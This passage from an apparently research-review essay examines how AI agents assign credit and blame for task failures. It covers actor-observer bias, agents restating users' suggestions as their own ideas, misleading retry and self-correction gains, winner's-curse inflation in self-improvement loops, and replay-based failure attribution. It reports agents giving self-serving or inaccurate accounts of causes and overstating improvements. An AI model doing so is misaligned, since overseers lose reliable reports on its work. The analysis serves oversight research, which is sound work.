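The asymmetry appeared in 5% to 29% of the human-agent cases and 23% to 31% of the agent-agent cases. Nearly all the models changed their answers far more often in the actor's favour than in the opposite direction, which the reverse columns count. A model that merely answered inconsistently would change its answers equally often in both directions. The exception is GPT-5.1 in the human-agent cases, where five changes against one could easily be chance.

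These results don't show which role is wrong, because the failures have no true cause to check the answers against. If each failure did have a single cause, exactly one of the two answers would be wrong whenever the roles disagreed. GPT-5.1's actor and observer answers disagreed in 26 agent-agent cases, so at least 13% of its answers across all agent-agent cases would be wrong, but the errors could be in either role.

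Agreement between the roles doesn't show accuracy either, since a model that always blamed the agent would always agree with itself. GPT-5.1 came close to this when the other party was human, blaming the agent from both roles in 94% of cases. When the other party was an agent, the figure was 42%, and both roles blamed circumstances in another 32%. I would read the 94% as deference to users, except that GPT-5.1 wrote the two sets of records separately and may have made the agents look worse in one set. Changing "user" to "planning agent" in the same record would show whether deference explains the 94%.

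Models may also judge machines in general more harshly than they judge people. *Road rage against the machine* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like people, tended to assign more blame to driverless cars than to human drivers.

### A failure with a known cause

In their second test, Li, Wu and colleagues used two-stage tasks. A search step retrieves evidence, and an answering agent uses it to answer a question about a financial report (from the FinQA dataset) or to write a database query (from the Spider dataset). If the search missed necessary evidence, the correct verdict is an external cause. If the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong, the answering agent is at fault. The third possible verdict is that the answer was right.

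This rule assigns blame according to who did their part correctly, which can differ from causal influence. An agent given incomplete evidence gets the verdict "external" even if it would also have failed with complete evidence. But the rule provides an answer key, which the invented records lacked.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give the same verdict whether it acts as the agent or the reviewer. They first trained it on examples written by GPT-5.1. In each example, the agent or reviewer starts with the typical reaction of its role, such as an agent complaining about missing material, then checks that reaction against the evidence and gives a verdict. Every case appears twice, once from a defensive agent and once from a critical reviewer, with the same verdict. They then used GRPO, with rewards for the format, the correct verdict and the correct answer to the task.

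| | FinQA: correct verdicts | Spider: correct verdicts | FinQA: actor-observer asymmetry | Spider: actor-observer asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 51.2% | 33.0% | not measured | not measured |
| Prompted in both roles | 50.0% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to follow the three steps | 57.6% | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| After training | 71.2% | 61.4% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
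| Always giving the commonest verdict | 42.1% | 65.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is calculated from the number of cases of each kind. On Spider, the search and the answer were both fine in 672 of 1,034 cases, so a program that always replied "the answer was right" would beat the trained model in accuracy without diagnosing any failures. The trained model evidently does something more useful than that, but showing how much more would require balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy. On FinQA, the trained model's improved accuracy is well above what any constant answer would achieve.

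Just adding a second role barely improved accuracy, so a developer can't assume that an agent will diagnose its failures better when it has a reviewer to argue with.

When the researchers dropped the reward for the correct verdict and kept the other two, GRPO made the asymmetry more common. On Spider, the model showed it in 10.6% of cases after learning only from the written examples, and in 27.2% after GRPO without the verdict reward. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. The FinQA results moved in the same direction by smaller amounts. So rewarding right answers seems to have made ungraded statements about causes worse, at least in one small model.

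### Taking over the user's idea

An agent can also be wrong about where an idea came from. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions to tasks that agents could often solve without them. The suggestions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, from 77.2% to 68.8%.

The failure rate rose from 22.8% to 31.2% after bad suggestions, which gives a rough estimate of how often the suggestions were to blame. If a bad suggestion never helps, then (31.2 − 22.8)/31.2, or about 27%, of the failures that followed one would not have happened without it. An agent would therefore be wrong about nearly three-quarters of these failures if it always blamed the user, and about the rest if it never did.

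The agents often talked about the suggestion as their own. In one task, the user wrote that the fix belonged in a function called stack, and Gemini 3.5 Flash then wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". To count such cases, Wu and colleagues had a language model collect every statement in which the agent attributed an idea to someone ("I think", "the user suggested") and pick out those about the planted suggestion. First-person statements of this kind more than doubled compared with runs of the same tasks without the suggestion.

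The comparison allows for ideas that the agent would have had anyway, but it doesn't quite establish that agents confuse the source of an idea. An agent that has just read an idea will discuss it more in any wording, so the first-person rate needs to be compared with the rise in statements that credit the user. The planted suggestions also all began with "I think", which the agents may have copied along with the rest. Rewriting them as "a colleague says the bug is in the stack method" would be an easy way to check this.

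If the effect is real, agents are taking the blame for users' mistakes. One agent wrote that it had "initially" thought the bug was a data-cleaning problem, but that was the user's theory. An overseer who read only that sentence would blame the agent for the false start and might give the next agent the same bad advice.

### Judging strangers

Researchers need to know how a model judges others before they can tell whether it favours itself. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, asked ten models to divide credit and blame between two contestants who try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, which is the percentage of that strength they use. Most of the models judged contestants by force, whereas people judged them by how hard they tried and could have tried.

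In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested three GPT models on 55 pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. In some pairs, the contestants differed in strength but applied the same force. Suppose the box needs a force of 5, and one contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 20% of it, while the other has a strength of 2 and uses all of it. Each applies a force of 2, so the box stays put, and only the stronger contestant could have lifted it by trying harder. The models blamed such contestants about equally, whereas people put more of the blame on the stronger one, who had held back.

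The GPT models assigned credit much as people did. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 to 0.90 after successes, but at −0.11, 0.20 and 0.46 after failures, with GPT-4 doing best. These were 2024 models giving a single number, and current models that reason first may well do better. The weakness is still relevant because blame for a failure depends on what somebody could have done and didn't, which a record of actions doesn't list.

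Llama-3.3-70B was tested in both *Actual or counterfactual?* and the foraging game. In the first, its ratings of strangers correlated more strongly with force after successes (0.66) than after failures (0.49). In the foraging game, its position likewise affected its credit more than its blame. So part of what looks like a bias about itself may be a general difficulty with failures.

The 0.031 may also reflect general generosity. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models, again including Llama-3.3-70B, why named people had succeeded or failed. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to difficulty or luck, although this varied a good deal by model and by the person's gender, nationality, race and religion. The models thus applied the self-serving pattern to people unconnected to them. The foraging agents rated only rounds they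 had played themselves, so their ratings can't show whether the 0.031 depended on judging their own play. Having a third copy of Llama divide the credit for the same rounds would test this.

### How far role and audience matter

The designs differ in whose action the model judged and in what would count as a right answer:

| Experiment | Whose action the model judged | What the answer can be checked against |
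|---|---|---|
| Foraging game | Its own | The partners' shares must add up to 1 |
| Ambiguous failures | An invented agent's, presented as its own or another's | Only its answer in the other role |
| Retrieval failures | Another model's, presented as its own or another's | Whether the evidence was complete |
| Planted suggestions | Its own | Who had the idea first |
| Box lifting | Fictional strangers' | People's ratings and theories of responsibility |

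None of these experiments compares the share of credit or blame a model states with a measured share. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) made that comparison for people. Participants classified items with the help of an automated system. The researchers set the abilities of both, so they could calculate how much the person should contribute. They also measured how much the person did contribute and asked participants how much they thought they had contributed. Participants judged their own contribution quite accurately, and rated another person in the same position about as they rated themselves.

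The clearest evidence that models favour themselves comes from experiments that change only a label, but these test judgments of quality, not of causes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action safer and more correct when they believe they took it, especially when they had just generated it. The ambiguous failures and the retrieval test might therefore understate the asymmetry, because the "actor" in them was reading about something it had never done. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave work a higher score under their own label than under another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another's.

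In conversation with a person, models can show the opposite bias. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models explain their mistakes about which author was a teenager. A search of the explanations found language blaming the text or the setup in 4 of 603 sessions. By comparison, Qwen3-4B, as the actor, blamed circumstances in 45 of the 100 human-agent failures. The models and tasks differ too much to tell what accounts for the gap. Going by GPT-5.1's 94%, I'd guess that newer models have learned to take the blame when talking to a user, largely regardless of who was at fault.

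Self-critical explanations are poor evidence that a model can identify its mistakes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and opened 108 of 114 by thanking the user. In separate sessions on the same task, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models and the highest stated confidence.

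## Tests of retries, self-correction and picking the best attempt

An agent that fails a task can often try again. If the next attempt works, the agent may attribute the success to whatever it did in between, such as reading an error message or writing down what went wrong. Whether it is right depends on how often the next attempt would have worked anyway.

### How repetition imitates learning

If each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success and the agent learns nothing from failing, three attempts all fail 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, so the agent succeeds within three attempts 65.7% of the time. If it writes a reflection after every failure, it solves about 30 tasks in 100 on the first attempt and about 36 more after reflecting. It could truthfully report that more than half of its successes followed a reflection, even though the reflections had no effect.

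The opposite error comes from assuming that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose half of 2,000 tasks have a 60% chance per attempt and the other half 10%:

| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 35.0% |
| Second | 400 | 900 | 330 | 25.4% |
| Third | 160 | 810 | 177 | 18.2% |

The agent's chance on any given task never changes, but its success rate falls because the easy tasks drop out sooner. Three attempts solve 1,207 tasks, or 60.4%, while an agent that treated every attempt as an independent 35% chance would expect 1 − 0.65³ = 72.5%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows a large gap in practice. GPT-5.4 solved 75.9% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one attempt. The same formula predicts 99.9% for five attempts, but the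 model solved 87.1%.

The falling rate can also hide a benefit. If reflecting raised the success rate of second attempts from 25.4% to 30%, an agent that compared 30% with its usual 35% would conclude that reflecting had hurt. It should compare the 30% with the success rate of second attempts made without reflecting, on tasks that have already failed once. *RetryRoute* (2026), a system that chooses which model should retry a failed image edit, estimates such rates from logged requests with the same history of failures, by taking the share whose next attempt passed. For kinds of request with few records, it adds 20 hypothetical cases that succeed at the overall rate. With 3 successes in 10 cases and an overall rate of 15%, the estimate is (3 + 0.15 × 20)/(10 + 20), or 20%.

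Retries can also do worse because the failed attempt stays in the model's context and misleads it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

In an invented example, an agent attempts a ten-step task with an error rate of 5% per step, which rises to 10% once a failure is in the context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and each retry with probability p₁ = 0.90¹⁰, or 35%. At least one of three attempts succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 94% if each attempt starts with a clean context.

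### Fresh attempts as the control

If success falls across ordinary retries, the log can't show whether the remaining tasks were harder or the agent was misled by its own failure. To find out, an experimenter needs to retry the same failed tasks the same number of times by resampling, which means starting each attempt with nothing carried over.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did this with 378 short programming tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from 2024. When the first program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts. Depending on the condition, it saw only the original task, or also the failed program with one of three additions:

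| Share of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test results seem to add 12.2 points for the smallest model compared with a single attempt. But fresh attempts add 18.3 points, so looking back at the failure lowered the model's score by 6.1 points compared with starting over. Without the second row of the table, a developer would wrongly conclude that looking back helped.

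Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding test results to the bare failure notice had no detectable effect. Seeing the failed program with that notice lowered performance most, by 13.8 points, for the weakest model tested, a small DeepSeek-Coder. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the drop was 1.9 points, which could be noise. An agent whose first attempt is usually good apparently loses little by seeing it when retrying, but all these models are far weaker than current ones.

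### A second look with no new information

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Both answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. The three tasks were rating film reviews from 1 to 10, matching mathematical explanations to answers, and reasoning about the order of events. About five non-expert crowdworkers answered each question.

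People improved on all three tasks. Their accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83% to 88%, and their average squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models got worse at rating films. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06.

For the models, Tao and colleagues also ran a control in which the model answered again without seeing its first answer. Compared with this control, seeing the first answer led to significantly worse results in six of 15 pairings of model and task, no clear difference in eight and significantly better results in one. In that one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on the order of events when it saw its first answer and 53.0% when it didn't. Tao and colleagues write that no such case occurred, but their table lists it. The overall pattern still supports them, since a second look without new information was mostly no better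 than answering afresh.

The contrast with people is less certain. Tao and colleagues report the fresh-answer control only for the models, so some of the people's gain may have come from answering twice. The prompt also described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked whether the model agreed. A neutral prompt reduced the damage to the film ratings but did not remove it. Two newer models also lost points on the mathematics task, about half a point for GPT-5-mini and one point for GPT-5.2.

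In a further test, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each first answer was right. With that information, a simple program could keep the right answers and replace each wrong one with a random pick from the other three options. Starting from GPT-4o's first answers, the program would score 86.7%, while GPT-4o scored 86.5%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17% of their wrong answers, half of what random picking would achieve, while DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%. An agent that improves after being told it was wrong may therefore have understood its mistake or may only have ruled out one option.

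In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that they found many claimed gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers or on better prompts at the feedback stage. An experimenter with access to the answers can retry only the failures, so even bad retries cannot lower the score.

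Later studies have not always included the control. Tie, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) that one self-correction method raised average accuracy on difficult science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. They compared it with a single ordinary prompt and with step-by-step reasoning, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain could have come from several fresh attempts.

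### When feedback beats starting again

Stronger agents can gain more from feedback than from extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. In one condition the attempts were independent, and in the other each retry used a summary of the previous attempt and its test result. The models solved 82.0% of tasks on average with independent attempts and 87.1% with feedback. The difference is only four or five tasks and comes from two runs, but all three models did better with feedback.

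Without test results, the order reversed. The model scored 72.3% when it chose the best of five independent attempts itself, and 69.3% when it revised its work four times and submitted the last version. A single attempt scored 68.2%, so most of the gain from revision depended on a reliable external signal.

In a separate comparison on grade-school mathematics, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B solved more problems on a fixed budget when it was shown its last answer and told that the answer was wrong. With a budget equal to one attempt per problem, it solved 39.9% of them, compared with 25.1% under a baseline that apparently just repeated the question. The 8-billion-parameter version did not benefit.

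Letting an agent change its memory and tools while it works may help more. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. Wang and colleagues did not compare this with fresh attempts, but an agent does better in these games by learning rules it can't know at the start.

Current agents still sometimes repeat a failed approach. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested agents on terminal tasks in which something had unexpectedly changed. GPT-5.5 retried a failed strategy, or a superficial variant of it, in 9.8% of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 15.2%, and Kimi-2.6 in 18.1%. Half the time, GPT-5.4-mini followed one such retry immediately with another. If the changed condition blocks the strategy, repeating it doesn't improve the chance of success.

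These experiments all measure what retries achieve, but no study seems to have asked an agent to estimate it. A direct test would stop the agent after a failure and ask how likely a fresh attempt is to work, and how likely an attempt using its reflection is to work. The experimenter would then run both kinds of attempt many times from the same point. The difference between the agent's two probabilities is its estimate of what the reflection contributes, which the experimenter would compare with the actual difference in success rates.

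### Rewarding a reflection when the retry succeeds

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write better reflections on their failures. After a failure, the model explains what went wrong and tries again with that explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, the algorithm rewards only the words of the reflection.

Much of that reward can go to reflections that made no difference. Suppose a plain second attempt succeeds 25.4% of the time, as in the table of easy and hard tasks, and a reflection raises this to 30%. Then 30 out of 100 reflections earn the reward. If reflecting never causes a retry to fail, about 25 of those 30 retries would have succeeded without it.

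Training can average out luck in the retries because it uses GRPO, which compares several reflections on the same failure. If retries succeed 30% of the time after a useful kind of reflection and 25.4% after a useless one, telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 750 retries of each. That is feasible in training, where each update used 256 failures. An agent that draws a conclusion from a single successful retry may be misled by luck.

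A second problem, which more retries won't fix, is that GRPO compares the model's reflections only with each other, not with attempts made without reflection. If every reflection hurt, as happened with Verma's smallest model, training would still favour the least harmful ones. Leaving the reflection out of one or two attempts in each group would show whether reflecting helps at all.

The results don't show how much the reflections helped, either. Before training, a reflection and a second attempt raised Qwen-2-7B's score on a function-calling test from 66.4% to 69.4%, correcting 9% of its failures. After training, they raised it from 72.2% to 77.3%, correcting 18%. But the tables don't include second attempts without a reflection. The trained model would probably correct more failures on those too, because its first attempts had also improved.

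In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use retries in a way that lets luck affect training more directly. Their agent diagnoses a failed run, names the step where it went wrong and restarts from there. If the retry scores higher than the original, they count it as a verified correction and train the model to imitate the diagnosis. If restarting without a diagnosis succeeds a quarter of the time, a quarter of worthless diagnoses will pass this check. As with keeping only successful runs, more data would not fix this. Restarting several times from the same step without the diagnosis would show how much the diagnosis had added.

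### Retrying a call that may already have worked

Some retries have side effects even if the first attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a service to create a bug report, the request times out, and a search finds no new report. The first request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have created a report that doesn't appear in the search yet. The retry determines whether a report exists only if the first request failed. Otherwise, it creates a duplicate.

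*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays each of an agent's decisions in all three situations. It counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first request ended without effect, or if the retry reuses that request's original idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it.

With the rules stated and the original key available, GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 40 of 40 decisions. When the prompt also mentioned an invalid key, described as an "Alternative key string", Luna retried safely in 39 of 40. When the invalid key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes. All three models ran without reasoning on four software tasks.

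Scoring by outcome would have given Luna credit for luck. Replaying each of the 40 decisions made with the "Candidate recovery key" in three situations gives 120 outcomes. Of these, 41 ended with exactly one report and the task marked complete, but 11 of the 41 came from unjustified retries that were harmless only because the first request had failed.

A second study suggests that a model's choice to retry may not rest on a stable estimate of whether the first request worked. When the prompt left the service's guarantees vague, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if retrying was the first option on the list. Liu and colleagues scored only the choices, so the study doesn't show how likely the models thought each situation was.

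Stronger models also make these mistakes in longer tasks. Liu and colleagues cite results from Limbo, a test by Li in which agents can wait and check again. When the first request finished late, GPT-5.6 Sol created a duplicate in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate.

### The best of ten equal variants

Agents that improve themselves often write several versions of a prompt or program, test each one and keep the best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each test score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 3.1 points better than it is. An error of 2 points is realistic. Ye and colleagues ran the same web-browsing agent without memory three times on 180 tasks, and its scores had a standard deviation of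 2.0 points.

If the versions do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the independent measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the real share is s²/(s² + e²). When both are 2 points, the top scorer of ten leads the average by about 4.4 points, and half of that lead is real. The top scorer is still the right choice among the ten, but its score is a poor estimate of what the agent achieved.

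Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this error in systems that rewrite instructions and keep whatever scores better. They scored the results on 600 questions that the systems had not used for selection. These are the gains when the systems selected on only 16 questions:

| System and task | Gain on the 16 selection questions | Gain on the 600 other questions |
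|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B rewriting its own good instruction, sorting questions by type | +12.5 | −2.2 |
| The same, sorting bank customers' queries | +14.1 | 0.0 |
| The prompt optimiser GEPA, sorting questions by type | +38.8 | +19.2 |
| GEPA, sorting bank customers' queries | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| GEPA, grade-school mathematics | +6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection questions, GEPA's two gains differed by at most 3 points. In a preregistered study of older Qwen models, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

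Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results. The simple rule may already be cautious, because a version that scored well by luck is hard to beat on the same questions. Hu and Tang had more success correcting the reported gain by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had not used. This took about a tenth of the loop's testing budget, removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A real gain of 3 points would still often be misreported, and Hu and Tang did not test agents or code.

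Wang and colleagues tested agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, tools and memory around a model). The agents revised their harnesses using 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the researchers chose the best harness using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but its result would not support an agent's claim to have improved.

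Retraining a model on its own answers can produce the same illusion. Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly learned if the old model never solved it in 128 tries and the new one does at least once. But an unchanged model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 28% chance of failing all 128 tries, and then a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice with no retraining in between, and the model seemed to learn 7 of 25 competition problems by this measure, though it solved each of the seven only once in the second test.

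Xu and colleagues then tested the untrained model eleven times and used the pooled results as the baseline. Among 22 problems it had rarely or never solved, learning from a stronger model clearly improved results on 8 to 11, while three forms of self-training did so on at most 2. Training also made results worse on some problems, which a count of new successes would miss. In a larger set of 1,163 problems, the trained models lost 88 to 106 that the original usually solved, compared with 8 apparent losses when the model had not changed.

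## Finding the decisive step by replaying a run

Fresh attempts show what a whole retry achieves, but an overseer can also test whether a single action made the difference by replaying the run. The overseer restores the recorded state just before the action, changes or removes the action, lets the agent continue, and compares how often it succeeds with and without the change.

### From a recording to an estimate

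Suppose an agent restarted a service at step 12 of an incident and reported that the restart fixed it. An overseer with a test copy of the system could check the claim like this:

1. Rebuild the system as it was before step 12, either from a saved snapshot or by running the first 11 actions again, and confirm that each gives the recorded result.
2. Show the agent the record of those 11 steps, and replace the restart with the baseline, such as waiting.
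3. Let the same agent continue with the same tools and remaining budget but new random draws, then test whether the service came back.
4. Do the same with the restart left in place.
5. Repeat both versions many times and subtract one success rate from the other.

A single replay is weak evidence of whether a step changed the outcome. If services recover 60% of the time without a restart and 72% with one, a replay without the restart will probably end in recovery, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that restarting does nothing. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 240 runs in each condition. Larger effects require far fewer runs. In the earlier example, services with a frozen process recovered 10% of the time without a restart and 70% with one. If the restored state contains a frozen process, about a dozen runs in each condition are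 enough.

A control replay that keeps the original action is important, even though the recording already shows what followed that action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replayed 62 failed runs of small agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. When the replay kept the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed in 28% of continuations. Without this control, a useless correction would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

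*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If every continuation has a 28% chance of success whatever the agent does at that step, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 81% of the time.

### What a restored state leaves out

The comparison is fair only if both versions start from the same state as the original run, and a snapshot can omit part of that state without any obvious sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which a fixed script chose the actions and tools failed at random 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but in 20 of the 24 states they departed from the original run because the snapshot did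 not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Adding that position removed every difference. The final grades matched even before this fix, so such an error might not affect a comparison of average success rates, but it might invalidate a claim about what would have happened in one particular run.

The agent's record also has to match the system's state. If the overseer deletes the restart from the agent's history but leaves the service restarted, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen.

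Language models add their own randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at their most deterministic setting. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 536 failures of multi-agent systems at that setting by feeding back the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen point. The recorded failure recurred in 81% of the replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns.

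Other people's responses are the hardest part to restore. A replay cannot make a customer forget an email, and there is no record of how the customer would have answered a different one. Shah's method leaves out real tools with side effects for a similar reason. Some tests use a language model to play the customer, but the choice of model can change the results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), switching that model lowered the score of a text-based failure detector from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. If no stand-in is credible, the overseer has to withhold the action in a random share of future cases.

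### Two repairs, either of which was enough

Suppose agent A rolls back a faulty update while agent B moves traffic to a spare server, and either repair alone would have ended the outage. If the run is replayed without one of the repairs, the other still ends the outage. Removing one repair at a time would therefore suggest that neither agent affected the outcome, although the outage would continue if both repairs were removed.

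The Shapley formula averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the repairs could be made. Whichever repair comes first ends the outage, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each agent gets half the credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works through the same problem with three agents that give identical perfect answers, and each gets a third of the credit.

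Removing one repair at a time also misleads when both repairs are necessary:

| | Credit to A and B from removing one repair | Shapley credit to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either repair is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both repairs are necessary | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

In the second row, the removal test assigns twice the available credit. Shah checked the Shapley estimate on a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, and the estimate assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a true total of 0.91. But the Shapley column is the same in both rows, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether the system would manage without one of the agents, and the removal test can be used for that.

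The answer also depends on what the other agent may do during the replay. Suppose B checks the service first and acts only if it is still down. In the real run, A fixes the outage and B does nothing. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* describes a replay in which the remaining agents generate new responses from the point where the removed agent would have taken its first turn. Without A, B would then fix the service, so the Shapley formula would give B half the credit for a repair it never made. If the overseer instead keeps B inactive, as it was in the real run, A gets all the credit. The paper also claims that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work. That is true if the second agent can only copy, but one that could have done the work alone earns as much as the first.

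### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also affect the outcome by changing what others do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this part of an action's effect from the rest. In the paper's example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overruled the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

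To split the 82 points, the researchers first keep the ventilation but have the clinician and the AI take all the later actions they would have taken after the better choice. These actions alone give a 37.4% chance of success. The other 44.6 points come from the better choice's effect on the patient's condition. The researchers then use the Shapley formula to divide the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician claimed all 82 points for the better choice, nearly half of that credit would depend on good decisions that both of them still had to make.

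These figures describe what would have happened to this patient with the same luck, which records alone cannot show. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced the measure for effects that pass through other agents, shows that the measure can be calculated under an extra assumption. The assumption is roughly that luck which makes a good result more likely after one action also does so after another. Replays with new random draws do not need this assumption, because they only estimate how an action changes the chance of success.

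### Reading the log instead

Replays are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to read the log and name the agent and step responsible for a failure. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Applying this definition requires a replay, but the labels come from three experts who read the logs and argued until they agreed. The experts each spent 23 to 31 hours reading and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

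The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% expected from random guessing.

Published scores have risen since then, but a simple rule can also score well:

| Test | Where the labels come from | Accuracy in naming the exact step | Simple rule for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Three people reading logs | 28% (best published) | 12% (always the last step) |
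| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Three people reading logs | 52% (best published) | 16% (always the first step) |
| Who&When Pro, text game | An error inserted at a known step | 56% to 59% (three general models) | 100% (a classifier that reads each step alone) |

Who&When Pro, the 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp count it among the few tests that execute the run again with one error inserted. The insertion leaves traces in the text game, where the agent's written reasoning nearly always stops at the faulty step. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao (2026) added more reasoning after the error. Untrained models scored lower but lost at most 9 points, so their scores probably reflect more real checking. On 55 natural failures from another test, GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn in 54.5%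 of cases, compared with 20% for a classifier that saw only the current turn's words. The figures for Who&When are from Naagarajan and Streif, and those for Who&When Pro are from Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution*.

Some failures have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 11% contained a database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. In the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Among failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. An agent that stops too early causes its failure by omission, so an overseer would have to add an action to the replay rather than remove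 one.

### Labels against replays

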